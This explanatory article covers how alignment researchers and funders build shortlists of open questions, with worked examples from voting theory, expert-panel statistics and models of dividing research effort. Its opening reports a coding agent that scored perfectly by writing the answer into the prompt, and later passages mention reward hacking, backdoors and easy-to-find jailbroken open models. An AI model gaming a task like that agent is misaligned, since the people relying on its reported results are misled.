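# Convening alignment researchers to agree on a shortlist of open questions: methods and pitfalls

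## What a shortlist of open questions is and how one is made

AI alignment is research into how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Developers train models against goals that a computer can score, and those goals only approximate what the developers want. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, summarises a talk in which the MIT researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a small example. He asked a coding agent to improve the prompt for a toy planning problem, and the agent reached a perfect solution by writing the answer into the prompt. Such a shortcut could do a great deal of harm in a system that acts on its own at scale. There are far more unsolved problems of this kind than people and money to work on them, so researchers and funders regularly try to agree on which to take up first.

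### Questions, agendas, catalogues and shortlists

An open question is an unsolved problem stated clearly enough for a researcher to start on it and tell whether they have made progress. "How do we make AI safe?" does not qualify. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) includes the question of how anyone could verify that a developer trained a model only on the data it claims to have used. A researcher can propose a method and see whether a dishonest developer gets past it. The paper also includes the question of whether governments should try to moderate the pace of AI progress, which is important but has no comparable test.

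A research agenda is a connected programme of work based on a shared view of what makes alignment hard and how people might solve it. The research group LawZero, for instance, is betting that intelligence can exist without agency, so that a system could reason about the world without wanting anything. Iulian Serban, who presented this work in Seoul, argued that patching or steering today's models cannot produce a safe system. Anyone who accepts that view will give most questions about patching and steering a low rating, however well posed they are.

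A shortlist is a small set of open questions that somebody picks from a catalogue to work on first. A catalogue is a list of open questions that its compilers intend to be complete and do not rank. Anwar and colleagues call their text an agenda, but it covers many programmes of work and is closer to a catalogue. It has 18 challenges and more than 200 questions, each requiring roughly as much work as a doctoral dissertation. At four years per dissertation, answering them all would take about 800 researcher-years.

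### From candidates to a shortlist

In nearly every exercise, organisers collect candidate questions, merge duplicates, ask people to rate what remains, and then select the shortlist. A well-documented case comes from AI security, the neighbouring field of protecting AI systems from attack and misuse. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), researchers convened 14 experts from industry, government and civil society to brainstorm projects. The researchers consolidated the submissions, and the experts then scored the projects for importance and discussed them.

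When collecting candidates, organisers decide whom to ask and what to show them beforehand. The security researchers found their experts through individual outreach and professional networks. They aimed for a balance of sectors, but eight of the 14 experts came from cybersecurity and AI and three from AI policy and national security. The researchers also sent out an initial project list before the event. People tend to propose what they know, and reading a list first is likely to make their suggestions resemble it. Scope matters as much as who is invited. Anwar and colleagues chose to leave out speculative challenges and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what an agent is and how it should reason). Questions excluded at this stage cannot reach the shortlist, and the ratings will not show that they are missing.

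Merging questions requires deciding how broad each item should be, though it can look like clerical work. In the security workshop, the researchers did it themselves. Suppose twelve experts each vote for the question they consider most urgent. Seven favour something in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and five favour the oversight of AI agents. If interpretability is a single item, it wins by seven to five. If the organisers keep it as three separate questions, its votes may divide three, two and two, and oversight comes first. When experts score every item instead of casting one vote, splitting can have the opposite effect, because three closely related questions may all score highly and fill three places in a top ten.

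There is no natural standard for how broad each question should be. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) covered backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, in a subsection under "Monitoring". Three years later, Anwar and colleagues made backdoors and data poisoning one of their 18 main challenges.

Organisers choose the criteria and scale for the rating stage. Importance and tractability are common criteria. Importance is how much harm people would avoid if the question were answered and the answer used. Tractability is how much progress a stated amount of money and time would produce. Some exercises add neglectedness, meaning how few people already work on the problem. A coarse scale can fail to separate the questions. In a later post, Hendrycks and his co-writers rated research areas on all three criteria using dots. All four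 areas under alignment got three dots for importance and three for neglectedness, and three of the four tied on tractability.

Selection needs a rule for turning ratings into a list, and different rules can produce different lists from the same ratings. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which announced the security agenda, presents one top ten by importance and another by cost-effectiveness. Shared resources, assessment protocols and incident-response practices ranked highest on cost-effectiveness. A funder who saw only one list could reasonably take it for the experts' view of what should come first.

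Where to cut off the list is also a choice. Suppose 14 raters score the items, and the average scores of the tenth and eleventh items differ by 0.1 points. If one rater raises their score for the eleventh item by two points, its average rises by 0.14 and it moves into tenth place.

### The usual formats

Formats differ mainly in how much the experts see of each other's views before they commit themselves.

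In an author-written list, a few people write down the problems they consider most pressing, and colleagues comment on the draft. Such a list takes little effort to make and is usually coherent, but readers cannot tell from it how many other specialists would have chosen the same problems.

In a survey, many specialists answer the same questions separately. The *Expert Survey* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) drew on 53 specialists in 2025. Respondents can't influence one another, but they also can't correct a colleague who has misread a question.

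The Delphi method is a survey in which experts also share their reasons. They rate anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and arguments and may revise their ratings. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, reported a Delphi study in which 272 experts prioritised kinds of risk rather than research questions.

The nominal group technique is a meeting in which participants write down ideas alone, share them in turn, discuss them, and then vote in private. Writing first protects ideas that a confident early speaker might crowd out, and voting in private protects junior participants from pressure by senior ones.

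A scored workshop, such as the one behind *AI Security Priorities*, is looser. Participants brainstorm in groups, organisers tidy the results, and participants score them. The security researchers mixed sectors and specialities within each breakout group and gave every room a trained facilitator and a notetaker who followed a common guide. These measures matter because much of the persuasion happens in conversation and isn't recorded in the scores.

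A few people draft a consensus document and revise it until a larger group is willing to be named on it, as with Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Being named shows that a person could accept the document as a whole, but not how they would rank its parts.

Many gatherings with "alignment" or "research directions" in their titles do not rank anything. FAR.AI's workshop in Seoul on 6 July 2026 brought together nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations. The event page, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), lists identifying "promising directions for research and coordination" as one aim. The talks and panels ranged from the geometry of a model's internals to national regulation, and everything was off the record unless speakers chose otherwise. FAR.AI wrote afterwards that there was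 "no single conclusion", and offered its own reading that the field most needs trustworthy measurements and enforceable standards. Nobody voted on that reading, and FAR.AI had itself arranged the programme. FAR.AI also announced a smaller, invite-only meeting for September, the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* (2026), with the similar aim to "explore promising research directions".

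Such meetings can still supply candidate questions for the collecting stage of a ranking exercise. In Seoul, Alan Chan of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked for metrics that would show whether safety work is keeping pace with capabilities. Jiayu Shen of Alibaba said that checking a model against a whole behavioural specification, rather than against single clear-cut rules, is an unsolved problem.

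### History: problem lists before 2025

The best-known early lists are author-written. In 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", led to Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The paper drew on input from the attendees and on an initial draft to which Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah had contributed heavily. It covers economics, law, ethics and computer science, and groups the computer science problems under verification, validity, security and control. It cautions that its examples are not exhaustive. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the priorities, but they endorsed the document as a whole and did not rank its contents.

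A narrower list followed from six researchers at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, named five problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects
- preventing reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the task
- supervising systems when checking their work is expensive
- letting systems explore safely
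- keeping them reliable in conditions unlike their training

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covered problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments for each. It set aside more extreme scenarios because they could lead to imprecise speculation. Its problems were clearly easier to start work on than those in the broader document, but the focus on experiments also excluded any problem that nobody yet knew how to test.

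Two of the six, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, were also among the four who wrote the 2021 paper, which was presented as a revision with five years of hindsight. It divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, the last of which covers the setting where people operate AI, including its cybersecurity. Hendrycks and his co-writers later explained that they had written it for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

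By 2024 the lists had grown. "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models", led by Usman Anwar at Cambridge, had more than forty authors and a main text of about 100 pages. It listed 18 challenges, 13 of them fully technical. The paper was meant mainly to help junior researchers and newcomers find a topic, and it encouraged them to pick the sections that suited their interests. That is sensible advice for a doctoral student, but it does little to help a funder decide how to award ten grants.

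For each of the four documents, the authors wrote a draft, colleagues commented on it, and the authors made the final decisions. No panel ranked the questions. IAPS described its survey as the first to quantify expert priorities across a comprehensive taxonomy of the field.

### Why alignment is a hard case

Specialists define success differently. Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned when it is trying to behave as its developer intends, and note that such a system may still fail or do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues define alignment as building models that represent and safely optimise hard-to-specify human values. A question about whose values a model should hold is central to the second definition but peripheral to the first, so two careful raters could rate its importance very differently while agreeing on the facts.

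Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argued in Seoul that even a year of testing reveals little about a system's reliability, because serious failures are by definition infrequent. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* says of a reliably safe system that "we would not recognize one if we built it".

Checking a ranking against outcomes is harder still. Someone would have to answer the question, developers would have to use the answer, and observers would have to judge how much harm it prevented. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety solutions need the test of time as well as expert scrutiny, and cite Kempe's peer-reviewed proof of the four colour theorem, which stood for years before anyone found the flaw. That delay was tolerable in mathematics, but if the harm in question is a catastrophe, people may not learn that a panel ranked badly until the catastrophe happens.

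The people best able to judge the questions also stand to receive money for answering them. Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2015 priorities, was president of the Future of Life Institute, which funds AI safety research. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge a grant from the institute's programme that supported Paul Christiano, one of the six authors. Hendrycks and his co-writers gave three dots for importance to making models averse to seeking power, and mentioned in the same entry that they were working on it. People usually work on what they already believe to be important, so none of this shows that anybody rated in bad faith, but a specialist's high rating partly reflects their choice of career. Consulting more widely changes the mix of interests without removing them. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), working with the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, consulted researchers in ten countries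 as well as funders, who have their own programmes to defend.

Ratings also go out of date quickly. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI reported in Seoul that closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service, had become much harder to jailbreak (to get past their safeguards) within a year. He thought the remaining work on closed models needed good engineering and broad adoption more than scientific breakthroughs. He saw no such improvement in models that anyone can download, and fifteen minutes of searching was enough to find a jailbroken copy of Google's Gemma 4. A panel that had rated "preventing jailbreaks" as one item in mid-2025 would have needed to split it into separate items for closed and downloadable models a year later, and rate both again.

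Further advances could change how important a question is, as well as how tractable it is. In a talk summarised in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026), Lewis Hammond advised students to consider how future AI capabilities might change which problems matter. Chan was concerned in Seoul that automated AI research could bring new capabilities faster than safety research and policy can absorb them. Some questions do remain relevant for years. Reward hacking was on the 2016 list, and ten years later Maksym Andriushchenko told the Seoul audience that his benchmark for AI research agents needs a dedicated judge to detect it.

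## How separate judgements are combined into one ranking

Whoever runs a rating exercise has to combine many separate opinions into one list. The theory of how to do this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. His 1785 essay is well known for an argument for trusting majorities and for a case where majority preferences contradict each other.

### When a majority beats its members

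Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose a panel has to decide whether a grant would prevent more harm if spent on interpretability or on the oversight of AI agents. If each judge has the same probability of choosing correctly, above one half and independently of the others, the majority is more likely to be right than any single judge. That likelihood rises towards certainty as the panel grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties).

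If eleven judges are each independently right 60% of the time, the probability that exactly k of them are right is C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of eleven. Adding this up for k = 6 to k = 11 gives the probability that the majority is right, which is about 0.75. With three such judges the majority is right 65% of the time, and with 101 it is right 98% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right only 25% of the time.

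The theorem applies only if a correct answer exists independently of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) argues that in politics the obstacle is often an ambiguous question rather than a missing fact. Alignment panels can have the same problem. "Which topic matters most?" may have one right answer for a judge who counts expected deaths and another for one who counts only the chance of extinction.

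Equal votes can also make a group less accurate than its best member when skill varies. If one expert is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 74% of the time. Weighting votes by skill would solve this, and *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem (2021)* shows that the theorem's conclusion is unlikely to hold without weights that track competence. But organisers in alignment have little to base such weights on, because hardly anyone has a record of past rankings that events have confirmed or refuted.

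A split vote need not mean that the panel has failed. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent judges will appear divided. With twenty judges who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two judges end up on each side in about 61% of votes. A narrow margin does make the majority less reliable. With 14 judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. Six votes on each side cancel out, so the odds in favour of the eight are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to one. By the same reasoning, a unanimous vote of 14 would give odds of more than 100,000 to one, but that figure is not credible for a real panel because the judges' errors are correlated.

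### Shared reading and the effective size of a panel

A secret ballot stops judges from influencing one another, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that judges who have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods and use the same concepts tend to make the same mistakes. This applies to alignment researchers who trained in the same few groups and read the same papers, even if they never discuss the ballot.

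Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of judges. Suppose each judge's rating contains a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average of n ratings then has variance (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average of m independent ratings would have variance σ²/m. Setting these equal gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, credit the formula to Kish (1965). Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

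If ρ is 0.2, fifty experts count as 50/10.8, or about 4.6, independent experts. The effective number never passes 1/ρ, which is five, however many more the organisers invite. A panel of 14, the size of the one behind *AI Security Priorities*, would count as 3.9, and a panel of 272, the size of Slattery's Delphi study, as 4.9. If the organisers of the smaller panel could reduce ρ to 0.1 by inviting people with more varied backgrounds, their 14 experts would count as 6.1, more than the panel of 272. These values of ρ are only illustrative, but they show why recruiting a different kind of expert can help more than recruiting many more of the same kind.

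The formula measures how much averaging steadies a result, but it does not convert directly into the chance that a majority is right. To estimate that chance, it helps to model where the correlation comes from. In one classical model, every other judge copies an opinion leader with some probability. If ten of the eleven judges from before copy the eleventh half the time, each judge is still right 60% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls from 75% to about 62%, barely better than the leader's alone. *Bridging Dependence (2026)* builds on a version of the jury theorem that allows for such a leader, for judges of unequal skill and for more than two options, which is closer to how a panel works with a long list.

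In another model, the common cause is the evidence. On three questions out of four, the published literature supports the right answer, and each judge is right 70% of the time. On the fourth, the literature is misleading, and each judge is right 30% of the time. Overall, each judge is right 60% of the time, as before. A majority vote of eleven judges is now right 71% of the time, and no panel can exceed 75%, because a larger panel is more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the general theorem behind this example, which is due to Dietrich and Spiekermann.

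Researchers can measure correlated error when they know the right answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* did this for a panel of nine AI models that graded test items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Anyone who treated unanimity as near-proof would have accepted all 51 errors. The figure does not carry over to a panel of people, because AI models may share more of their training than human experts do. But nobody can run the same check on alignment priorities, because there are no known right answers to compare them with.

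Discussion before the vote can raise the correlation further. Bertalanič and Fortuna model each round as removing a fixed share of the remaining disagreement. If ρ starts at 0.2 and each round removes a quarter of the remaining disagreement, ρ reaches 0.55 after two rounds, and fifty judges then count as only 1.8 independent judges. In their experiments with thirty AI agents on hard arithmetic problems, the effective number of distinct answers stayed at about 1.8 when agents debated but grew to about six when they only rechecked their own work. Mixing different families of models was the only change they tested that raised the upper limit on this number.

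But discussion also spreads information. A judge who hears a new argument may become more accurate while becoming more like everyone else. In the same experiments, individual agents corrected more errors than they introduced, but the teams that debated did no better overall than those whose members rechecked alone. This is a reason for organisers to collect private ratings before any discussion, so that they can keep the ratings from before and after and compare them.

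### A majority that goes round in a circle

The jury theorem in its basic form covers two options. With three, a majority may have no consistent ranking at all. Suppose three experts rank interpretability, oversight and agent foundations as follows:

- Expert 1: interpretability, oversight, foundations
- Expert 2: oversight, foundations, interpretability
- Expert 3: foundations, interpretability, oversight

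Suppose two of three experts prefer interpretability to oversight, two prefer oversight to foundations, and two prefer foundations to interpretability. Each expert's ranking is coherent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. If the chair settles the matter by two votes in sequence, the topic held back until the second vote wins. For example, if the first vote is between interpretability and oversight, interpretability wins it and then loses to foundations.

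In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that this is not a peculiarity of majority voting. He considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking, and asked which rules meet some modest-looking conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any combination of rankings the experts might submit.
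- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every expert puts oversight above foundations, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no expert whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of any two topics depends only on how the experts order those two.

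Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Comparing topics two at a time and following the majority fails on social ordering, as the example shows. Most rules that organisers use give up independence instead.

### Four rules and one set of ballots

The choice of rule for combining ratings can matter more than any single expert's opinions. Suppose nine experts rate four topics from 0 to 10. Four of them share one set of ratings, three share another and two share a third. Plurality counts only first choices. Approval voting counts the experts who find a topic good enough, which here means rating it 6 or more. The Borda count gives a topic three points for each first place, two for each second, one for each third and none for last. The mean rating averages the experts' ratings for each topic.

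| Topic | Ratings by four experts | Ratings by three experts | Ratings by two experts | First choices | Approvals | Borda points | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4.7 |
| Oversight | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 16 | 6.3 |
| Backdoors | 6 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 6.2 |
| Foundations | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 6.7 |

Each rule picks a different winner. Interpretability gets the most first choices, although five of the nine experts put it last and it would lose a head-to-head vote against any other topic. Backdoors get the most approvals because all nine experts find them acceptable, though only two put them first. Oversight wins the Borda count, although nobody put it first. Foundations have the highest mean score because three experts gave them a 10.

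Each of these results is valid, because the rules measure different things. Plurality voting selects the topic with the largest group of enthusiasts, approval voting selects the one with the fewest objectors, and the mean gives more weight to strong conviction. A funder with one grant to award may care about conviction, while the editor of a document that nine people must sign needs to know about objections. Organisers can choose the rule that suits their purpose, but they need to choose it before they see the ratings. Otherwise they can choose whichever rule produces the winner they want.

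The ballots also show the effect of giving up independence. If all nine experts moved backdoors to last place and kept the other three topics in the same order, foundations would overtake oversight under the Borda count, by 19 points to 18, although no expert has changed which of the two they prefer. Deleting backdoors from the list has the same effect, with foundations ahead by ten points to nine. Under such a rule, the organisers' choice of which weak candidates to keep on the ballot can determine which strong candidate comes first.

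Experts can also exploit these rules. If the two who favour the backdoors topic raise their rating of it from 7 to 10, its mean rises to 6.9 and it wins. Under the Borda count, an expert can lower a rival topic's score by ranking it last. Borda is said to have replied indignantly that he had designed his scheme for honest people. Alignment experts may be as honest as anyone, but many would receive money if their own topic came first.

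### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A ranking shows that an expert prefers oversight to foundations, but not by how much. Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he thought it could not be meaningfully compared between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen replied that using richer information may be justified when someone is judging how good options are for society rather than counting votes. A priority-setting panel is arguably making that kind of judgement.

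When experts give grades, some rules satisfy all five conditions, restated for grades. One ranks topics by their median grade, the middle grade when all are sorted. On the ballots above, oversight has a median of 7, backdoors 6, foundations 5 and interpretability 2. The median also resists exaggeration. If two experts raise their grades for backdoors from 7 to 10, its median stays at 6. The mean satisfies independence too, provided that experts do not adjust their grades for one topic when other topics are added or removed.

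This escape works only if the experts use the scale in the same way. If one expert gives a 10 to anything useful and another reserves it for work that might prevent extinction, comparing their scores may reveal no more than comparing their rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow notes that a result closely related to his impossibility theorem then applies. Sen found that measuring each person's strength of preference does not help unless the measurements are comparable between people. So it is worth attaching a description to each point on the scale, such as a stated amount of harm avoided, and having the experts first grade the same few practice items.

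A panel can also avoid cycles if its members judge the topics along one shared line. Suppose everyone places the topics in the same order, say from immediately testable to highly theoretical, and likes topics less the further they lie from a personal favourite point. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, pairwise majorities then always produce a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The three-expert cycle fits no such line, because the middle topic would have to be nobody's last choice, and every topic is somebody's. Discussion sometimes helps people to see a dispute along one dimension, even if they still favour different points on it.

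Some theorists doubt that independence is worth having. Gerry Mackie objects that in the 2000 US presidential election, independence would make voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to the comparison of Al Gore and George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot. Iain McLean defends independence, arguing that rules without it are open to gross manipulation. McLean's worry seems more practical for a panel with money at stake.

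### How the division of topics changes the winner

The rules also respond differently when organisers split one topic into several. When each expert has a single vote, as in the earlier example of interpretability and oversight, splitting the more popular topic can move the other into first place.

Under the Borda count, splitting a topic can help it instead. Suppose five of nine experts favour oversight and four favour interpretability. Oversight wins if each topic is one item. But suppose the organisers split interpretability into two items, tracing a model's internal computations and detecting deception, and every expert ranks tracing above deception. First place earns two points and second place earns one. The four interpretability supporters rank oversight last, so they give tracing 8 points and oversight none. The other five experts rank oversight first and tracing second, giving oversight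 10 points and tracing 5. Tracing wins by 13 points to 10. Supporters of a minority topic could therefore gain by persuading the organisers to list it twice.

Approvals and mean ratings do not divide in this way, because an expert can fully support both parts. But if importance means the total harm that an answer would prevent, half of a large topic is usually less important than the whole, so a list that mixes broad and narrow items will favour the broad ones. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking how much a fixed sum of money would achieve on each item. They can also test a result by merging the items that look most alike, recounting, and checking whether the top of the list stays the same.

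### Why multiplied scores depend on the numbering

Many exercises ask for separate ratings of importance and tractability and then multiply them, as the IAPS survey does for its promise score. This makes sense in principle, because if a solution would prevent a certain amount of harm and a grant buys a certain fraction of that solution, the product is the harm the grant prevents. But it works only if both ratings are on a ratio scale, where zero means none and 4 means twice as much as 2, and ratings from 1 to 5 rarely are.

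When topics are ranked by multiplying importance by tractability, the order can depend on how the rating scale is numbered. Suppose topic A scores 4.8 for importance and 2.0 for tractability on a scale from 1 to 5, and topic B scores 3.1 and 3.0. A ranks first, with 9.6 to B's 9.3. If the same five boxes are numbered 0 to 4 and the experts tick the same ones, A's scores become 3.8 and 1.0 and B's become 2.1 and 2.0, so B ranks first, with 4.2 to A's 3.8.

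The ranking reverses because relabelling lowers A's product more than B's. If x and y are the original scores, subtracting one from each gives (x − 1)(y − 1) = xy − (x + y) + 1. This takes away the sum of the two scores, which is 6.8 for A and 6.1 for B. The gap is even larger at the bottom of the scale, where a topic with the lowest possible tractability can still score 5 on the first scale if it is important enough, but always scores zero on the second.

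Adding the scores avoids this problem, because moving every label down by one lowers every topic's total by the same amount. But a topic on which no progress is possible can still score well by being important. A better remedy is to ask experts for quantities, such as the percentage of a problem that a million dollars would solve. Where they can't give quantities, organisers can calculate the ranking under both numberings and treat any two topics that swap places as tied. *AI Security Priorities* remapped the scale its experts had used, so this check is relevant to its list too.

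Multiplying average ratings can also produce a ranking that contradicts a preference every expert shares. Suppose one expert gives a topic 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, a second gives it 1 and 5, and both give a rival topic 3 and 2. Each expert's ratings multiply to 5 for the first topic and 6 for the rival, so both prefer the rival. But the first topic averages 3 on both criteria, for a group score of 9, while the rival scores 6. If the organisers multiply each expert's ratings first and then average the products, the rival ranks higher, by 6 to 5.

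### Agreeing on a conclusion without agreeing on the reasons

Simple yes-or-no votes can produce the same conflict between the parts and the whole. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. A majority accepts that each condition is met, but every employee rejects the purchase because each doubts a different condition.

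The example carries over directly to a panel that will shortlist a question only if it is important, tractable and neglected:

| | Important? | Tractable? | Neglected? | Shortlist it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Expert 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Expert 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the organisers count votes on each criterion and apply the rule themselves, the question goes on the list even though every participant opposes it. Counting votes on the last column instead keeps the question off, but the published reasons then contradict the decision.

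List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule will not fully remove the problem. They considered procedures that accept any combination of coherent individual views, give no member special weight and treat every proposition alike. No such procedure can guarantee a group position that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. It can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results, but members may disagree about which propositions are the premises. It can hand the decision to one person or a small committee. Or it can leave some matters undecided and endorse only what a very large majority accepts.

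The exact threshold for that last option is (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of propositions. If each proposition needs more than that share of the vote, the group's endorsements are sure to be consistent. The table has four propositions, so the threshold is 75%, and a panel of 14 would need 11 votes. With twenty propositions the threshold is 95%, and all 14 would have to agree. Requiring near-unanimity keeps a long joint document consistent, but it leaves out whatever the panel's members dispute.

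The dilemma also arises when any one of several reasons would be enough to shortlist a topic. Suppose three experts all want interpretability on the shortlist. One thinks it will expose deceptive models, another that it will help developers fix faults, and the third that it will let regulators inspect systems, and each rejects the other two reasons. The panel supports interpretability unanimously but rejects each reason for it by two votes to one. It could agree on the shortlist and still disagree about what the grant should pay for, because work meant to expose deception may be of little use to a regulator.

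## Whether a research field gains from agreeing

Researchers who agree on the most promising question still have to decide how many of them should work on it. Even if fifty researchers all believe that interpretability is the best bet, they shouldn't necessarily all work on it, because the fiftieth may add very little. Philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of this problem that help show when a field should concentrate its effort and when it should spread it.

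### The case for concentrating

Without agreement, researchers often duplicate work. Several teams may build near-identical test environments because they don't know about each other's work. Teams that do know each other's plans may race to publish first. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research argues that this competition lowers the quality of research, and that subsidies for collaboration can help by weakening the incentive to cut corners. A funder who wants to pay for collaboration has to know which questions several teams would be willing to share, and a shortlist can identify them.

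Newcomers and funders also need somewhere to begin. Comparing the 200-odd questions in a catalogue like Anwar and colleagues' is a large job for a doctoral student and a larger one for a foundation with no technical staff, but a list of ten is manageable. People who pick from the same ten get colleagues, shared data and reviewers who know the problem.

Critical mass is a stronger argument, because a small team can make almost no progress on some problems. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) models such problems with an S-shaped curve. If an approach has probability p of success with unlimited staff, and needs m researchers to reach that probability, then n researchers have probability p(3x² − 2x³) of success, where x = n/m. A tenth of the necessary staff therefore has less than 3% of p, while half the staff has half of p.

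Suppose ten researchers can choose between approach A, which has a 0.6 chance of success, and approach B, which has a 0.4 chance, and each approach needs all ten. If six work on A and four on B, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is only about 0.47, assuming that the outcomes are independent, so all ten should agree on A and stick to it. But if each approach needs only five people, putting five on each raises the chance to 0.76, so they should split up.

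### The case for spreading out

In Kitcher's best-known example, chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. X-ray crystallography gives each of them a better chance than guesswork with toy models, so every chemist sensibly chooses crystallography. But in the story only the toy models would have worked, so the chemists never find the structure.

The danger is greatest when the first few people on an approach make most of the difference. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ) and B with probability 0.4(1 − 0.7ⁿ), where n is the number of researchers on each. Each extra person now closes 30% of the gap between an approach's chance of success and its maximum. The chance that at least one approach succeeds is one minus the product of their chances of failure. With six people on A and four on B, that is 1 − (0.471 × 0.696), or about 0.67.

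| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.583 | 0 | 0.583 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.576 | 0.120 | 0.627 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.565 | 0.204 | 0.654 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.551 | 0.263 | 0.669 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.529 | 0.304 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.499 | 0.333 | 0.666 |

The tenth person on A raises its chance of success by less than one percentage point, whereas the first person on B raises B's chance from zero to 12%. Assigning one of the ten researchers to B would be worthwhile even if B's ceiling were only 6%. The bottom rows of the table are also nearly equal, so a panel can get most of the benefit without precise estimates, as long as it avoids the top row.

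Kitcher gives a general solution for returns of the form p(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra staff. With N researchers in all, the best number to put on A is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings of A and B. In the example k is about 0.36 and the formula gives 5.6, so six people is again the best whole number. To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumed that the two approaches can't both succeed.

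The result depends on the size of the workforce. With only three researchers, all of them should work on A, and someone should try B only once there is a fourth. A small laboratory may therefore be right to concentrate even if the field as a whole should not.

It depends even more on how far the approaches share their weaknesses. If A would succeed in more than about 82% of the cases where B does, splitting the researchers six and four is worse than putting all ten on A. Two methods for reading a model's internals may both fail if the model doesn't store its concepts in a readable form. Dividing researchers between them then protects much less against failure than the table suggests. Shared weaknesses are separate from the correlation between experts' errors, which affects how well a panel judges the approaches.

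In the example, A and B are also two routes to one answer, so a second success adds nothing, but the questions on a shortlist are usually different problems. If A and B were two problems of equal importance, the expected number solved would rise from 0.58 with everyone on A to 0.83 with the six–four split, which strengthens the case for spreading effort.

### Whether researchers spread out by themselves

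Few researchers take orders about what to study, so a good division of effort depends largely on their own choices. Kitcher's chemists fail to divide their effort well because each one picks the method with the best prospects and ignores the others' choices. Kitcher then imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize, and assumes that everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. In the ten-person example, each researcher has a 5.8% chance of the prize when all are on A, and anyone who moves alone to B has a 12% chance. Researchers keep moving to B until seven are on A and three are on B, one person away from the best split.

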